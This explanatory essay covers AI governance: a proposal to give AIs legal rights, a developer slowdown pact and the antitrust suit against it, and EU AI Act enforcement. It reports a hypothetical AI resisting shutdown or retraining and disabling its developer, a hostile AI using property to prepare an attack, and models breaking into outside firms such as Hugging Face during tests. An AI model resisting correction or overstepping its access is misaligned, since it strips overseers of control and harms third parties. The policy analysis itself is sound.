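When the travel company forfeits a deposit, its AI agent loses no money of its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting future AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, so that they have assets to lose. They point out that corporations already have these rights without being human. Their argument concerns AGIs that pursue their own long-term goals, and doesn't depend on the systems being conscious.

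Such an AI would belong to the company that made it. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other. Threatening to punish the AI would do little more to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising never to switch it off wouldn't work well either, because people might break the promise later and because it gives the AI security only by taking something from people.

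Trade is different because it benefits both sides. For example, an AI might provide a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use for its own purposes. After thousands of such deals, either side would lose valuable future trade by attacking the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how trade could change the dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. If peace also brings each side trade worth 4, each gets 7 from peace, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking (1 instead of 0), so trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it.

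If the argument is right, it supplies something like the wage that makes an employee careful in situations nobody foresaw. It would partly make up for a developer's lack of control over its model. There are several objections, however:

- **Motives:** An AI cares about losing money only if it has lasting goals that money serves. Current agents may have no such goals, and giving them some could create the very conflict that Salib and Goldstein want to prevent.
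- **Identity:** Thousands of copies of a model can run at once. It is unclear whether a court should fine one copy, all of them or their common account.
- **Power:** Property could help a hostile AI hire people, buy computers and prepare an attack.
- **Bargaining position:** A sufficiently capable AI might gain more by taking resources than by trading for them.

On the last point, Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful trading partners even if AIs became better at every task. An AI's time might be so valuable elsewhere that it would still pay people to do some of the work. This is a good argument that trade could continue, but not that trade would always be worth more to an AI than the land and energy people use. Salib and Goldstein also say that such rights are "not a panacea", and discuss when to grant them and how to combine them with legal duties. Herbosch thinks today's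 agents are similar enough to ordinary products that existing law can handle them with some adjustments.

### Agreements between developers

The September calls for a joint slowdown offered a more immediate remedy. An agreement between developers removes the reward for releasing a product before a more careful rival does, although it doesn't repair any of the five conditions. It also weakens exit, because customers who want faster progress can't switch to a faster developer if all the leading ones have agreed to slow down.

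Agreements between developers can break antitrust law, which protects competition. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers, who want to represent others across the country, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

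The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It also cites a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

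The subscribers are asking for a court order to stop the alleged agreement and for triple damages. If a court decided that the slowdown had made a $20 subscription worth 5% less, the companies would owe each subscriber $3 a month, which is three times the $1 loss. For ten million subscribers, that would come to $360 million a year. Even a fairly weak claim could discourage companies from cooperating. Companies may also respond to the lawsuit by discussing such plans less openly, which would be bad for both safety and competition.

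Safety has not been a reliable defence in such cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that pressure to bid low would lead to dangerous work, but the court didn't accept this as a reason to suppress competition. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as an obstacle to weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

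Most of those experts opposed a special exemption for AI but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. A company could describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department intended to challenge it. A favourable reply would offer some reassurance but wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

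Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The subscribers' lead lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. His clients don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, but either may be slow to arrive because President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says that in Europe there is nobody to ask for a waiver.

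In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that AI developers could form a cartel, partly because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doesn't want to join one. If a large developer stays out, the others can't easily exploit their customers, but they can't control the pace of progress either.

Agreements between developers differ in how much they restrict competition. Sharing reports of dangerous failures, or letting the same outside experts inspect every company, would make risks easier to see while leaving the companies free to compete on price and quality. A joint limit on how capable new models may be would restrict competition much more, and would be harder to defend unless a government imposed it.

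### Europe's powers over developers

A public regulator can impose a common rule without asking competitors to agree on one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand information, test models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. OpenAI's sales are running at about $40 billion a year, so it could be fined up to about $1.2 billion.

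The Commission may soon use these powers over the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. It asked both companies for more information in October and plans to open formal investigations as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the incidents affected Hugging Face and three other firms.

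Such an investigation doesn't depend on customers noticing the harm or caring about it. The Commission can demand records that Hugging Face could only request, and a large fine would give developers a reason to protect outsiders. The Commission can't make developers control models they don't know how to control, but it could keep those models off the European market.

The Commission's power over tests is less certain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on sale. If that exemption applies, the Commission would have less power over the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face than over the chat assistants that customers can already refuse to buy.
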